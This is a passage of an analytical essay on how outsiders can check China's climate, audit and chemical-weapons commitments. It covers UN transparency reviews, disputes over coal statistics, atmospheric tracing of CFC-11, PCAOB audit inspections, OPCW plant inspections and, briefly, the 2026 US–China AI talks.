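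Seven experts reviewed the transparency report in the week of 15 September 2025, after sending more than 80 questions. They came from Brazil, Cuba, El Salvador, Japan, Norway, Russia and Türkiye. Many questions were about missing information, methods and the codes used for empty cells in tables. Gao and colleagues concluded that China should explain omissions instead of "skipping" them, and should include its answers in the next report. They work for the side under review, so they may describe the exchange too favourably, but their advice suggests that the review affected how Chinese officials prepare reports.

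Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom then sent China 19 written questions in April 2026. China's answers, published in the UNFCCC's *Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (2026), vary in quality. Japan asked which sectors or statistics were preventing China from reporting more recent emissions. China cited its vast territory and the time needed to collect and check data, but did not name any sectors. The EU asked a similar question and received the same answer word for word.

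New Zealand and the EU both asked China about its emissions projections. China replied that it still had no official model for making them and would not have any ready for its second transparency report either. This is a serious omission because China has promised that its carbon dioxide emissions will peak before 2030, and outsiders cannot compare that promise with an official forecast of when the peak will come or how high it will be.

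Canada asked about China's new method for calculating carbon intensity. China answered that it had extended the measure beyond energy to include some industrial uses of fossil fuels, such as making ammonia and methanol, and listed the categories. It did not show progress under both the old and new definitions, so Canada still could not tell whether the change made the target easier to meet.

Some questions came close to the forbidden subject of whether China was doing enough. Japan observed that China had already exceeded its 2030 target for wind and solar power and asked whether China would raise the target. China said it had no plans to, but pointed to a higher target for 2035. South Korea noted that non-fossil fuels supplied only 17.9% of China's energy in 2023, against a target of about 25% for 2030. China replied that the share had reached 21.7% in 2025. Governments can evidently apply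 some pressure by asking about progress, even though they are not allowed to criticize a policy directly.

China presented its report in open session on 13 June 2026 and afterwards answered two more questions in writing. Canada had asked about the remaining role of coal, and China (2026) replied that coal's share of primary energy had fallen from 72.4% two decades earlier to 53.2% in 2024. China gave no tonnages, and a country whose energy use is growing can burn more coal even while coal's share declines.

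### The United States stops reporting

None of the 19 questions came from the United States. In 2016 and 2017 it had been one of the few countries to ask questions at every session, and in 2018 it sent the only advance question that Mongolia received. But in June 2017 President Trump had announced that the country would leave the Paris Agreement, nine months after it joined in a ceremony with China. The withdrawal took effect in November 2020. The United States rejoined under President Biden in early 2021, and a second withdrawal under Trump took effect on 27 January 2026.

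The United States also failed to file the emissions inventory due in April 2025. It owed that report under the climate convention, so leaving the Paris Agreement did not remove the obligation. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from the convention as well, but the treaty requires a year's notice, so the United States could not formally leave before January 2027.

At Copenhagen, American negotiators could say they were asking China to accept a kind of scrutiny that the United States already accepted. By 2026, China was answering questions about its emissions, though incompletely, while the United States had stopped supplying some of the information on which such questions are based. Stricter rules for China in 2009 would not have prevented the United States from doing this, because a government can skip a report without penalty or leave the treaty.

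China has meanwhile begun to help train other countries' officials. In July 2026, China and the UN held a workshop on transparency reports in Wuhu for 27 experts from 24 developing countries. UN Climate Change (2026) announced there that 134 countries had filed their first transparency report, 86 had completed expert review, and 49 had answered questions from other governments. About sixty members of the Paris Agreement had therefore not reported a year and a half after the deadline.

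### Whether review improved disclosure

China disclosed much more after Copenhagen than before it. The delay between the newest data and the filing fell from seven years in 2012 to three in 2024. The second UN team pointed to specific gaps that China had filled after the first team identified them. In 2025 the government issued a formal plan for preparing its climate reports, and told South Korea that it had based the plan on its experience with the first transparency report.

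It is harder to show that foreign review caused most of this. China set up a group to coordinate climate statistics in 2014, three years before outside experts analyzed an update report. Its carbon market needed reliable company data whether or not foreigners asked for them. Beijing had promised to recalculate its 2005 emissions before the first UN team commented on the inconsistency. The duty to file a report may have had more influence than the questions that followed, because it made ministries assemble the figures.

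Review seems to have worked best on small technical points that China could easily fix. It has done less to produce the information another government would most want if it doubted China's word. By the end of 2024, China had filed inventories for only nine of the 28 years from 1994 to 2021, and some of the older inventories were not comparable with later ones because they used different methods. Climate Action Tracker (2024), which rates countries' climate policies, took most of its history of Chinese emissions from an independent dataset that covers every year from 1990 to 2022.

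In April 2026, Canada asked China whether it compared its inventory with measurements of gases in the atmosphere. Such measurements could help get around these gaps, because outsiders can use them to estimate emissions without relying on the government's statistics. China replied that its inventory team had tried some comparisons with published estimates as an internal check, but had found the atmospheric estimates too uncertain for regular use because they varied more from year to year than its own figures.

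## Checking China's emissions from outside the country

If outsiders could estimate China's emissions accurately without Beijing's help, the access the two governments fought over at Copenhagen mattered less than either thought. Researchers have tried to do this by comparing China's published statistics with one another and by measuring gases in the air.

### Two official totals for one country

China's National Bureau of Statistics publishes energy accounts for the whole country and for each of 30 provinces. The provincial figures should add up to the national ones. *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2012) calculated carbon dioxide emissions for 2010 from both sets and found 7.7 billion tonnes using the national accounts but 9.1 billion using the provincial ones. The gap of 1.4 billion tonnes was about as large as Japan's annual emissions.

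Coal accounted for 71% of the gap between the provincial and national figures. The bureau said the provinces had used different factors to convert fuels into a standard unit of energy. But the physical tonnes of coal should still have matched, and the provinces reported burning 3.9 billion tonnes while the national accounts showed 3.2 billion.

Guan and colleagues suggested that the national and provincial totals were both wrong. Local officials exaggerated economic output and then reported enough energy use to make it believable. The provinces' economic output added up to 9% more than the national figure, yet their totals for steel and cement, which use a great deal of energy, were only 2–3% too high. The national total was probably too low. Small mines and coal-washing plants often kept no records, and some that the government had ordered to close had reopened elsewhere. The government's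 energy-efficiency target also gave officials a reason to report less coal.

China later revised its national figures after a 2013 economic census, which in principle covered every business in industry and services. In ordinary years, only large firms report and statisticians sample the rest. Based on the results, the bureau raised its figure for 2012 coal use from 3.5 to 4.1 billion tonnes, according to Dialogue Earth. Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew calculated in *Uncertainties around reductions in China's coal use and CO2 emissions* that the revision added 925 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 11%, to China's emissions for 2013. The revision also nearly closed the gap between the national and provincial coal figures for that year.

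The bureau gave no detailed reasons for the revision. The US Energy Information Administration's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015) attributed it to well-known weaknesses in Chinese coal data, including the mismatch between national and provincial totals. The University of Melbourne noted that emissions estimates based on either the old or the new coal figures fell within the range of existing studies. The revision is therefore poor evidence of a successful deception, since foreign analysts already suspected the error and China published the correction itself.

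### Errors in the other direction

Emissions also depend on how much carbon each tonne of coal releases, and earlier estimates of this seem to have been too high. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2015), in *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production*, used measurements from 4,243 mines and a separate set of 602 coal samples. Chinese coal was about 27% ash, compared with 14% for American coal, so it gave less heat and carbon dioxide per tonne. They estimated its emissions per tonne at 40% below the UN climate panel's default value, although their published figures of 0.50 and 0.71 tonnes of carbon per tonne of coal imply a difference of about 30%.

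The study calculated fuel use from production, trade and changes in stocks instead of relying on consumers' reports. The resulting estimate of energy use for 2000–2012 was 10% higher than the national statistics. The cleaner coal more than offset the extra energy use, and the study's estimate of China's 2013 emissions was 14% lower than that of a leading international database.

Liu and colleagues estimated China's emissions in 2005, the base year of the Copenhagen pledge, at about 5.3 billion tonnes, 12% below the 6.0 billion China had reported to the UN. A few years later, China recalculated its 2005 emissions as 6.4 billion tonnes, further from the study's estimate. Other specialists challenged the study's figure for the carbon content of coal. Korsbakken and colleagues also noted that China had released higher energy figures after Liu and colleagues submitted their paper. Still, a study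 partly by scientists at Chinese institutions, using coal from Chinese mines, had concluded that China was overstating its emissions to the UN.

None of this work required foreign inspectors, but it depended on Chinese cooperation. Guan and colleagues used the bureau's yearbooks, and Liu and colleagues needed samples of Chinese coal. Most estimates of China's emissions that analysts call independent also start from Chinese fuel figures. Analysts can use these estimates to find inconsistencies in the figures, but they would have more trouble catching a government that published less or made all its figures agree.

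The access disputed at Copenhagen would probably not have uncovered the missing coal either. A UN team that spent a week in Beijing could have asked why the provincial and national figures didn't match, but anyone with the yearbooks could already see the mismatch. Only the Chinese government could count the small firms to find out how much coal they were burning.

### What an error does to an intensity pledge

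Because China's pledge was about a ratio, an error in its emissions figures can distort the result a lot or hardly at all, depending on when the error occurs.

Suppose that China reports a 45% cut in carbon intensity, which leaves 55% of the starting level. If emissions in the final year are really 20% higher than reported, the share that remains is 0.55 × 1.20, or 66%. The true cut is 34%, and China has missed its target of 40–45%. But if emissions in the starting year were also 20% higher than reported, the two errors cancel out and the cut is still 45%. In general,

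true share remaining = reported share remaining × (1 + *b*) ÷ (1 + *a*)

where *a* is the proportion by which true emissions exceed reported emissions in the first year, and *b* is the same for the last year. The formula assumes that the figures for economic output are correct.

Korsbakken and colleagues found that China's revision had raised reported energy from coal by 12–14% in every year from 2005 to 2013. Even if the revision had raised total emissions by 12% in the first year and 14% in the last, a reported cut of 45% would have become 44%. An error of hundreds of millions of tonnes a year would therefore have made almost no difference to measured progress on the pledge.

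The gap Guan and colleagues found was more worrying because it had grown. The provincial total was 5% above the national one in 2004 and 18% above it in 2010. If the provinces had been right in both years, a reported 20% cut in intensity over that period would actually have been about 10%. The later census suggests that the error in the national figures varied less than this, but nobody could have known that in 2010.

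A limit in tonnes has no such protection, because an error in the final year counts in full. It is also hard to tell whether emissions have stopped growing, as China has promised they will before 2030. Revisions to the figures for annual growth in coal use from 2001 to 2013 raised them by an average of 0.4 percentage points, with a typical spread of about 0.9 points either way. In 2015, preliminary figures showed that coal use had fallen by 2.9% the year before, and the International Energy Agency estimated that China's emissions had fallen by about 1.5%. Korsbakken and colleagues used the coal's energy content instead of its weight and concluded that emissions had probably risen by 0.8%.

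### The new measure of 2026

China can also change the result by redefining the ratio. *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions* (Myllyvirta, 2026) reports that China's annual cuts from 2021 to 2025 added up to 12.4%, well short of its 18% target for the period. The next five-year plan, published in March 2026, put the cut at 17.7%, using the change of method that Canada asked about in the UN process.

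The old measure covered all use of fossil fuels, including their use as raw material for chemicals. Analysts could closely reproduce it from official data on fuel and economic output. The new measure adds emissions from industrial processes such as cement-making and, in Myllyvirta's reading, leaves out fuel used as a raw material. Cement production had fallen by 30% over the five years while the chemical industry had grown quickly, so both changes helped China.

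Myllyvirta tried to reproduce the new result. The original figures implied that emissions had grown by about 1,430 million tonnes since 2020, and the new ones by only 690 million. Falling cement output and the carbon stored in plastics and other products, partly offset by growth in other sources, explained about half of the difference. About 380 million tonnes a year remained unexplained.

In Dialogue Earth's *China’s new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges*, three Chinese energy specialists defended the change, arguing that it brought industrial emissions under a binding domestic target for the first time and that China's 2030 pledge to the UN would still be judged by its national inventory. They also warned against calculating emissions from intensity figures, since China periodically revises its economic data. But they estimated the cut under the old measure at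 13–15%, which also falls short of the target, and they agreed that China should publish more detailed data more often.

The domestic measure need not alter the international pledge, but better access would help a great deal here. A reviewer entitled to see the bureau's calculation could probably find the 380 million tonnes, or show that Myllyvirta had made a mistake, without visiting any factories.

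### Measuring carbon dioxide from the air

Ground stations measure how much of a gas the passing air contains. Researchers start with an estimate of where emissions come from, use a wind model to calculate what each station should have measured, and adjust the estimate until the calculated and measured values agree. Satellites can supply similar data for places without stations. They measure sunlight reflected from the ground. Carbon dioxide absorbs particular wavelengths, so the amount of light missing at those wavelengths indicates how much of the gas the sunlight passed through.

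Carbon dioxide is difficult to trace in this way because plants, soils and oceans constantly absorb and release huge quantities of it. *Verifying Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2010), a study by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, put the increase in carbon dioxide near cities and power stations at 1–10 parts per million, in air that already contained nearly 400. The best planned satellite could measure to within 1–2 parts per million. If a city adds four parts per million and the instrument is off by one, the estimate of the city's emissions is off by 25%. An error in the wind speed adds to this, because a faster wind carries the gas away sooner, so the same increase means higher emissions.

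Repeated measurements reduce some of these errors, but in 2009 there were too few. The world had about 150 sampling stations, and NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatory, the satellite with the necessary precision, had failed on launch in February. Even if it had worked, it would have sampled only 7–12% of the land surface. The National Research Council judged that atmospheric estimates of a country's fossil-fuel emissions could be wrong by at least 50%, and in some cases by more than 100%. By comparison, many rich countries reported uncertainties below 5% in their own inventories of their fossil-fuel emissions.

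At the time of Copenhagen, outsiders could not check China's total emissions from the air. Obama may have had other evidence in mind when he spoke of monitoring by satellite, since the council considered only public data and intelligence satellites could certainly photograph power stations. But those photographs would not show how much coal China burned in a year.

The council thought that with a new satellite, more stations and measurements of radiocarbon, independent checks could soon be accurate to within 10% in some countries, though only to within 25–50% in others. Radiocarbon helps distinguish the sources of carbon dioxide because living plants contain it, while fossil fuels are so old that they no longer do. NASA launched a replacement satellite in 2014. Yet in 2026, as its reply to Canada showed, China still considered atmospheric estimates too variable for regular use. China has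 an interest in saying so, but continued difficulty separating fossil fuel emissions from those of forests would also explain swings from year to year.

Even measuring China's emissions to within 10% would not settle the disputes over its statistics. China emitted about 11.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from energy and industry in 2020, so a 10% error would be about 1.1 billion tonnes. That is more than the 2015 revision added to the figure for 2013 and about three times the amount Myllyvirta could not explain. Atmospheric methods are better at measuring changes over a decade, because an error that repeats every year affects the trend less.

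Satellites can also track other pollutants from burning fuel. Liu and colleagues found that China's energy use grew by 9.9% a year from 2000 to 2010, faster than the official 8.8%, and noted that satellite readings of nitrogen oxides fitted the higher rate. These gases stand out more clearly than carbon dioxide, but they are only a rough guide because power stations can filter them out while burning as much coal as before.

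The National Research Council expected national inventories to remain the core of any system. It estimated that significant improvements to the inventories of ten large developing emitters, such as China and India, would cost about $11 million over five years. A replacement satellite would cost $278 million. In 2009, better Chinese statistics were a cheaper and more accurate way to learn China's emissions than a satellite, as long as China was willing to share them.

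### The banned refrigerant

Air sampling worked much better for CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and insulating foam. It damages the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol banned its production worldwide from 2010. Governments reported that production had stopped. If that was true, the amount in the atmosphere should have fallen faster and faster, even though old foam would keep leaking the gas for decades.

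Instead, the decline slowed after 2012. Scientists announced in 2018 that emissions had risen, which suggested that somebody was making the gas again. Their data came from thirteen remote stations around the world, which was enough to detect the increase but not to show where it came from.

Two stations downwind of China, on Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, made it possible to trace CFC-11 emissions to the east of the country. Their readings jumped whenever polluted air arrived from nearby industrial regions, and the jumps had become larger since 2013. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used weather models to trace the polluted air back to its source. The researchers' account in Dialogue Earth, *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*, puts the increase at about 7,000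 tonnes a year, mainly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces. That was at least 40–60% of the global rise.

By 2019 emissions had dropped again. The figures below come from *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) by NOAA, the US agency that runs one of the two monitoring networks.

| Period | Global emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
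|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Years of raised emissions, from 2014 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

It is not certain that exposure made China enforce the ban. In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Park, Western and colleagues (2021) say only that the recovery was "perhaps" due to timely reporting and to action by Chinese industry and government. They also tracked carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and CFC-12, a related gas that factories usually make alongside it. Emissions of both fell one or two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017–2018. The paper that traced the gas to particular provinces appeared in 2019, too late to have started the decline. The 2018 announcement could have helped, as could investigators from the New York Times and the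 Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, who found evidence in China that year of continued production and use. Chinese authorities promised a crackdown. The improvement seems to have lasted, at least for CFC-12. In *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found evidence of a successful phase-out.

CFC-11 was easier to trace than carbon dioxide mainly because it has no natural source. Researchers had to allow for leaks from old foam, but not for forests and soils. Eastern China's CFC-11 emissions also roughly doubled, so researchers could detect the increase even with an error of about a quarter in their estimate. The same proportional error in China's carbon dioxide emissions would be about 3 billion tonnes. The treaty had also set permitted CFC-11 production at practically zero, so evidence of new production was evidence of a violation.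 Burning coal is not in itself a violation, and judging an intensity pledge requires economic figures that air samples can't provide.

Even with these advantages, the method could miss emissions. The researchers wrote that the puzzle would have remained unsolved if the factories had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south. Part of the global increase still has no known source. Air stations also detect a gas only after it escapes. Park and colleagues estimated that by 2019 eastern China held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in foam and other products than before 2013. Most of what the factories made in those years may therefore not have reached the air by the time the scientists raised the alarm.

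Detection did not always lead to a correction, either. Factories produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as a by-product of making another refrigerant. Air measurements showed that global HFC-23 emissions in 2023 were five times what countries had reported, and researchers traced 40% to eastern China, according to Environmental Health News' *China’s chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels*. An amendment to the Montreal Protocol requires countries to destroy the gas, but only "to the extent practicable". Even if the measurements are beyond dispute, a government whose factories release the gas can still argue that destroying more of it was not practicable.

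## When China has admitted foreign inspectors

Scientists traced CFC-11 to eastern China without Beijing's consent, but they could not enter the factories. China has allowed foreign inspections in two other fields, giving outsiders information they could not get from air samples or published statistics. American officials inspect the auditors of Chinese companies, and an international body inspects Chinese chemical plants. China refused the audit inspections for more than a decade, citing sovereignty as it had at Copenhagen.

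### The dispute over audit records

A company that sells shares on an American exchange must publish accounts that an independent auditor has checked. If a Chinese retailer reports $100 million in cash, the auditor should ask the retailer's bank to confirm the balance and keep the reply in its records, which are called work papers. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, inspects the work papers to see whether the auditor did the job properly. It does not verify the cash itself. Breidenich and Bodansky had suggested a similar arrangement for developing countries' unaided climate actions.

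Most countries admit inspectors from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. But in October 2009, two months before Copenhagen, China's securities regulator restricted access to audit work papers and required Chinese officials to lead any inspection on Chinese soil. It mainly cited national sovereignty and "state secrets", according to WilmerHale's *PCAOB and China Reach Agreement on Sharing Information*. China's securities law also forbids foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly in the country, and nobody may send securities documents abroad without official approval.

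China has at times given foreign inspectors limited access. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2022) recount in *柳暗花明*, a commentary for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, that American officials watched their Chinese counterparts inspect an audit firm in 2012. A year later, China agreed to hand over some work papers for investigations, but not state secrets. A pilot inspection followed, but the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, judged the access insufficient. As at Copenhagen, the two sides disagreed over whether verification should be international or domestic. The Americans wanted to inspect firms in China themselves, alone or jointly, while China wanted them to rely entirely on Chinese regulators.

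In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in the United States, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. The following month the Senate passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law in December. The act barred companies from trading on American exchanges if a government blocked the PCAOB from inspecting their auditors for three years in a row. According to Nanhai Today's *证监会坚决反对将证券监管政治化* (2020), China's regulator accused Congress of politicizing securities regulation and said it had repeatedly proposed joint inspections since 2019.

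Those proposals make it harder to credit the law with everything that followed, because they show that China was already willing to let Americans take part in inspections that it helped to run. But the law set a deadline for resolving the dispute and threatened Chinese companies' US listings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022), about 200 Chinese companies, worth some $1.3 trillion, were listed on American exchanges, and the law had probably prompted China to settle. By August 2022, US regulators had identified 159 companies as at risk of delisting.

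### What the two governments agreed

The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August 2022 but did not publish it, reportedly at China's request. Each government issued its own description, and the two differ.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of audits | The PCAOB alone decides, without consulting China | The two sides discuss inspection plans in advance |
| Documents | Inspectors see complete work papers | Inspectors receive papers through Chinese regulators |
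| Interviews | Direct access to everyone who worked on the audit | Chinese officials take part and assist |
| Sensitive data | Inspectors may view all of it and keep what they need | Special procedures apply, in line with Chinese data laws |
| Reciprocity | Not emphasized | Each side may inspect audit firms in the other's territory |

These accounts can be reconciled, because a Chinese official can bring inspectors a file without removing any pages and sit in on an interview without answering the questions. The arrangement let China say that foreigners were not gathering evidence on their own, while the Americans could say they had seen everything. But it also gave Chinese officials opportunities to delay or interfere, and the Congressional Research Service warned that they might do so. The Service was also concerned that China required the inspectors to work from Hong Kong, away from the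 mainland offices whose work they were judging.

The agreement set up a "view only" procedure for restricted data, such as people's identity details. Inspectors read the unredacted page but do not routinely take a copy. But according to the American account, as summarized by Xue and colleagues, the PCAOB could keep any information it needed to support a finding, including restricted data, and pass it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Che and Zuo (2023), in *中美中概股审计合作中的数据安全研究*, therefore saw risks to China's national security in data leaving the country and then passing from one American agency to another.

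China could also keep a company's secrets by taking it off the exchange. In May 2022, an SEC official, YJ Fischer, suggested that companies too sensitive to comply could delist voluntarily, which would let the rest stay listed. That August, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

### What the inspectors saw and found

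In its August *FACT SHEET* (2022), the PCAOB called the agreement "only a first step" and promised to test it. More than 30 of its staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong between September and November. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and examined eight audits. They deliberately chose the kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, such as those of large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries. On the first day, one firm disclosed new information that led the inspectors to add another audit to their list.

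The PCAOB's inspectors read thousands of pages, interviewed the auditors and took formal testimony from witnesses they had named in August. To test whether China would release documents, they asked for one batch halfway through the inspection and another at the end. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* of 15 December 2022 reported that Chinese officials had met both deadlines and redacted nothing. The board declared that it had complete access for the first time. It had reason to announce a success, but it could also have triggered the trading ban by reporting obstruction, and Congress was watching for leniency. Two weeks later Congress cut the period before a ban from three years to two.

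The final inspection reports, published in May 2023, identified serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. Such a deficiency means that the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence for it, which does not prove that the company's accounts were false. The PCAOB described the early results as typical of first inspections in other countries.

The findings led to penalties. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reported that the board had permanently barred a small Hong Kong firm and its only partner and fined them $75,000 for faults in audits of Luckin Coffee and two other companies. A PCAOB board member said that by December 2025 the inspectors had covered every mainland and Hong Kong firm then auditing a US-listed company.

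American officials have since become less confident in the arrangement. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that new PCAOB members would examine suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). A PCAOB board member had already noted in a September 2025 speech, *Financial Statement Auditors*, that about 70 mainland companies had listed in the United States that year and that most used auditors outside China. The PCAOB can inspect an auditor in Singapore without Beijing's permission, but that auditor may be badly placed to check a company's operations in mainland China.

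Still, the agreement has survived four years of worsening relations. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reported that the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China in October 2026 and watched his inspectors work in Shanghai, the first such visit by a head of the board. In 2022 the inspectors had worked only from Hong Kong.

### The search of the Yinhe

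China's experience with weapons inspection began badly. In the summer of 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China investigated and denied the accusation. According to ADST's *Spy vs. Spy* (2018), an oral history by US diplomats, the Americans had a cargo manifest from customs officials in Singapore that looked like good evidence. President Jiang Zemin repeated the denial to visiting members of Congress.

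The US Navy followed the ship for more than a month, and several Gulf states refused to let it dock. The United States had no legal right to board it on the high seas, so a search required China's agreement. The Los Angeles Times (1993) quoted an American official who expected China to consent, though not "with big smiles on their face". The Independent reported that China had offered to have the cargo checked in Dubai, and the two governments eventually settled on the Saudi port of Dammam.

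The search found no weapons chemicals. One US diplomat remembered it finding toys and ballpoint pens. Some American officials suggested that the crew had thrown the chemicals overboard, which the state shipping line called "absolutely impossible". Di Hua, a former Chinese missile engineer working at Stanford, offered another explanation. According to the Stanford University News Service, Hua had heard from sources in China that the chemicals were on the original loading list but that Chinese customs had stopped them. This would explain the American intelligence and mean that China's own controls had worked, but the account is second-hand and Hua's sources were anonymous.

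China demanded a public apology, and the shipping line claimed $12.93 million in damages, as the South China Morning Post's *Legal action threat over Yinhe search* reported. China received neither money nor an apology, although it had submitted to a search and the search had supported its denial. An official magazine, *Outlook*, said the accusation was not an isolated incident and reflected the fixed attitudes of "some Americans". For Chinese officials, the affair became an example of what can happen when a rival with a powerful navy makes an accusation and demands to inspect the evidence itself.

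The mistake also embarrassed the United States. "We looked like a bunch of Keystone Kops," said James Lilley, a former US ambassador to China, referring to the bungling policemen of silent films. The Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran* suggests that the embarrassment might have made Washington reluctant to confront China again without conclusive evidence. Washington still later sanctioned Chinese suppliers for selling poison gas ingredients to Iran.

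It is less clear that the affair changed Chinese policy on inspection. China had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, six months before the accusation. Despite resenting the American search, it ratified the treaty in April 1997, accepting a permanent system of international inspections for the same class of chemicals.

### Inspections of Chinese chemical plants

The convention bans chemical weapons but has to allow ordinary industry to use chemicals that could help make them. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Each government therefore declares the plants that make or handle certain chemicals above set quantities. The convention sorts these chemicals into three schedules, starting with nerve agents and other substances that have almost no peaceful use. A further category covers plants that make other organic chemicals and could be converted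 to make weapons.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body, chooses which declared plants to visit. It gives two days' notice for a plant on the second list and five days' notice for one on the third. Inspectors compare the plant's records with the government's declaration, walk through the buildings and sometimes take samples.

China had received 710 of these inspections by March 2025, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). The total was 260 in June 2011 and 467 at the end of 2016, and China has received about thirty inspections a year since then. In 2016, 28 of the 39 inspections were at industrial plants in ten provinces and cities, and inspectors took samples at one of them. The other eleven concerned chemical weapons that the Japanese army abandoned in China in 1945.

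Those old weapons gave China a reason of its own to want the treaty. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says they have been found in more than 120 places, and the convention obliges Japan to pay for destroying them. About a quarter of the inspections up to 2016 helped China hold Japan to its promises.

Factories also have secrets to protect, such as the design of a catalyst. Under the treaty's rules on "managed access", the inspected side may cover equipment, put away papers and switch off computers, as long as it finds another way to answer the inspectors' question. The inspectors can also set their instruments to compare a sample only with a library of relevant chemicals, which shows whether a banned substance is present without revealing the rest of the recipe.

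A government that wanted to make nerve gas would not declare the plant for routine visits. The treaty therefore provides for challenge inspections, in which any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory or under its control, declared or not. The OPCW's governing council can stop the inspection within 12 hours, but only by a three-quarters vote. The inspected country cannot refuse, although it can use managed access and has up to 108 hours after the inspectors land before it must let them inside the perimeter.

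These rules address much of what went wrong with the *Yinhe*. The accuser has to submit its case to an international body, whose staff carry out the search. If the accusation was abusive, the council considers whether the accuser should pay for the search. China was still wary, and warned in a declaration attached to the treaty that members must not abuse challenge inspections to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons.

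No country has ever requested a challenge inspection. The 710 visits therefore show that China tolerates foreign inspectors at plants it has chosen to declare. They are much weaker evidence of how it would respond to a short-notice demand to open an undeclared military site.

### A request that China refused

The inquiry into the origin of COVID-19 came closer to such a demand. A team of international experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) visited Wuhan in early 2021 and worked with Chinese scientists. Afterwards the WHO's director-general said the team had struggled to get raw data. When the WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of laboratories, China rejected the plan in July 2021. Four years later a WHO advisory group reported that China had still not supplied the genetic sequences from early patients that the group had requested, or full information about the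 laboratories.

The WHO case is the most serious evidence against the idea that China will open up to any neutral body. The WHO was not a rival, and China was a member. But no treaty gave the WHO a right to enter a laboratory, and no rules protected what its experts might see there. They were also looking for the cause of a pandemic that had killed millions of people, so a bad finding could have harmed China far more than the discovery of a few deficient audits.

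A smaller refusal in July 2026 is easier to explain. Members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited three Chinese cities but could not get meetings with some of the leading technology companies. *The Uninvited Inspectors* (2026), a commentary published on the state-run China Economic Net, noted that the commission had recently urged tighter export controls on China. No agreement entitled the members to meetings, and the companies could expect them to use what they learned to argue for more sanctions.

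### The conditions for access

The cases differ in several ways at once, which the table sets out alongside the review that the United States sought in 2009.

| Case | Inspector | Do others accept the same? | Cost to China of refusing | Protection of secrets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate review, 2009 | UN experts or other governments | Rich countries already did | Blame for a failed summit | Details still open | Weak review |
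| Audit inspections | A US regulator | Yes, on paper | Loss of American listings | "View only" data, Chinese officials present | Access from 2022 |
| Chemical plants | An international body | Yes, all members | Restrictions on trade in some chemicals | Managed access | Routine access since the treaty took effect |
| COVID-19 inquiry | Experts convened by the WHO | No comparable inquiry elsewhere | Criticism | No agreed rules | One visit, then refusal |

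Using an international inspector seems to help, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. China admitted the PCAOB, which belongs to its main rival, but did not give the WHO what it asked for. Reciprocity may matter more as a principle than in practice. China insisted on it in the audit agreement, although its regulators have few American auditors to inspect because hardly any American companies list their shares in mainland China.

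What China stood to lose by refusing fits these cases better. Chinese companies worth $1.3 trillion could have lost their place on American exchanges, and China's huge chemical industry would have suffered if the country had stayed outside the chemical weapons treaty, which restricts trade with non-members. China had no comparable loss to fear in 2009, since little of the money on offer was meant for it. However, both the audit and chemical inspection agreements also included detailed rules for protecting secrets, so they cannot show whether pressure would have worked without those rules. Eleven years of talks about audits produced very little before the American law threatened delisting, but China could also meet the law's demand without exposing everything. Its most sensitive companies could leave the exchanges, just as its most sensitive chemical sites could stay off the list of places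 open to routine inspection.

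## The US–China talks on AI in 2026

China opened its audit records and chemical plants under agreements that spelled out what inspectors could see. Its talks with the United States on AI are at a much earlier stage. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and their governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. According to the United States, they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government has announced a limit on the AI systems it may build or a way for one country to check the other.

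| Occasion | What the governments announced | Could the other side see a breach? | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing summit, 14–15 May | No signed agreement on AI | There was nothing to breach | None |
| American proposal, 20 September | Each country would report AI incidents that threaten national security | Only if the incident came to light some other way | None announced |
| Washington summit, 23–25 September | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | A missed meeting, yes; an unreported incident, often not | None announced |
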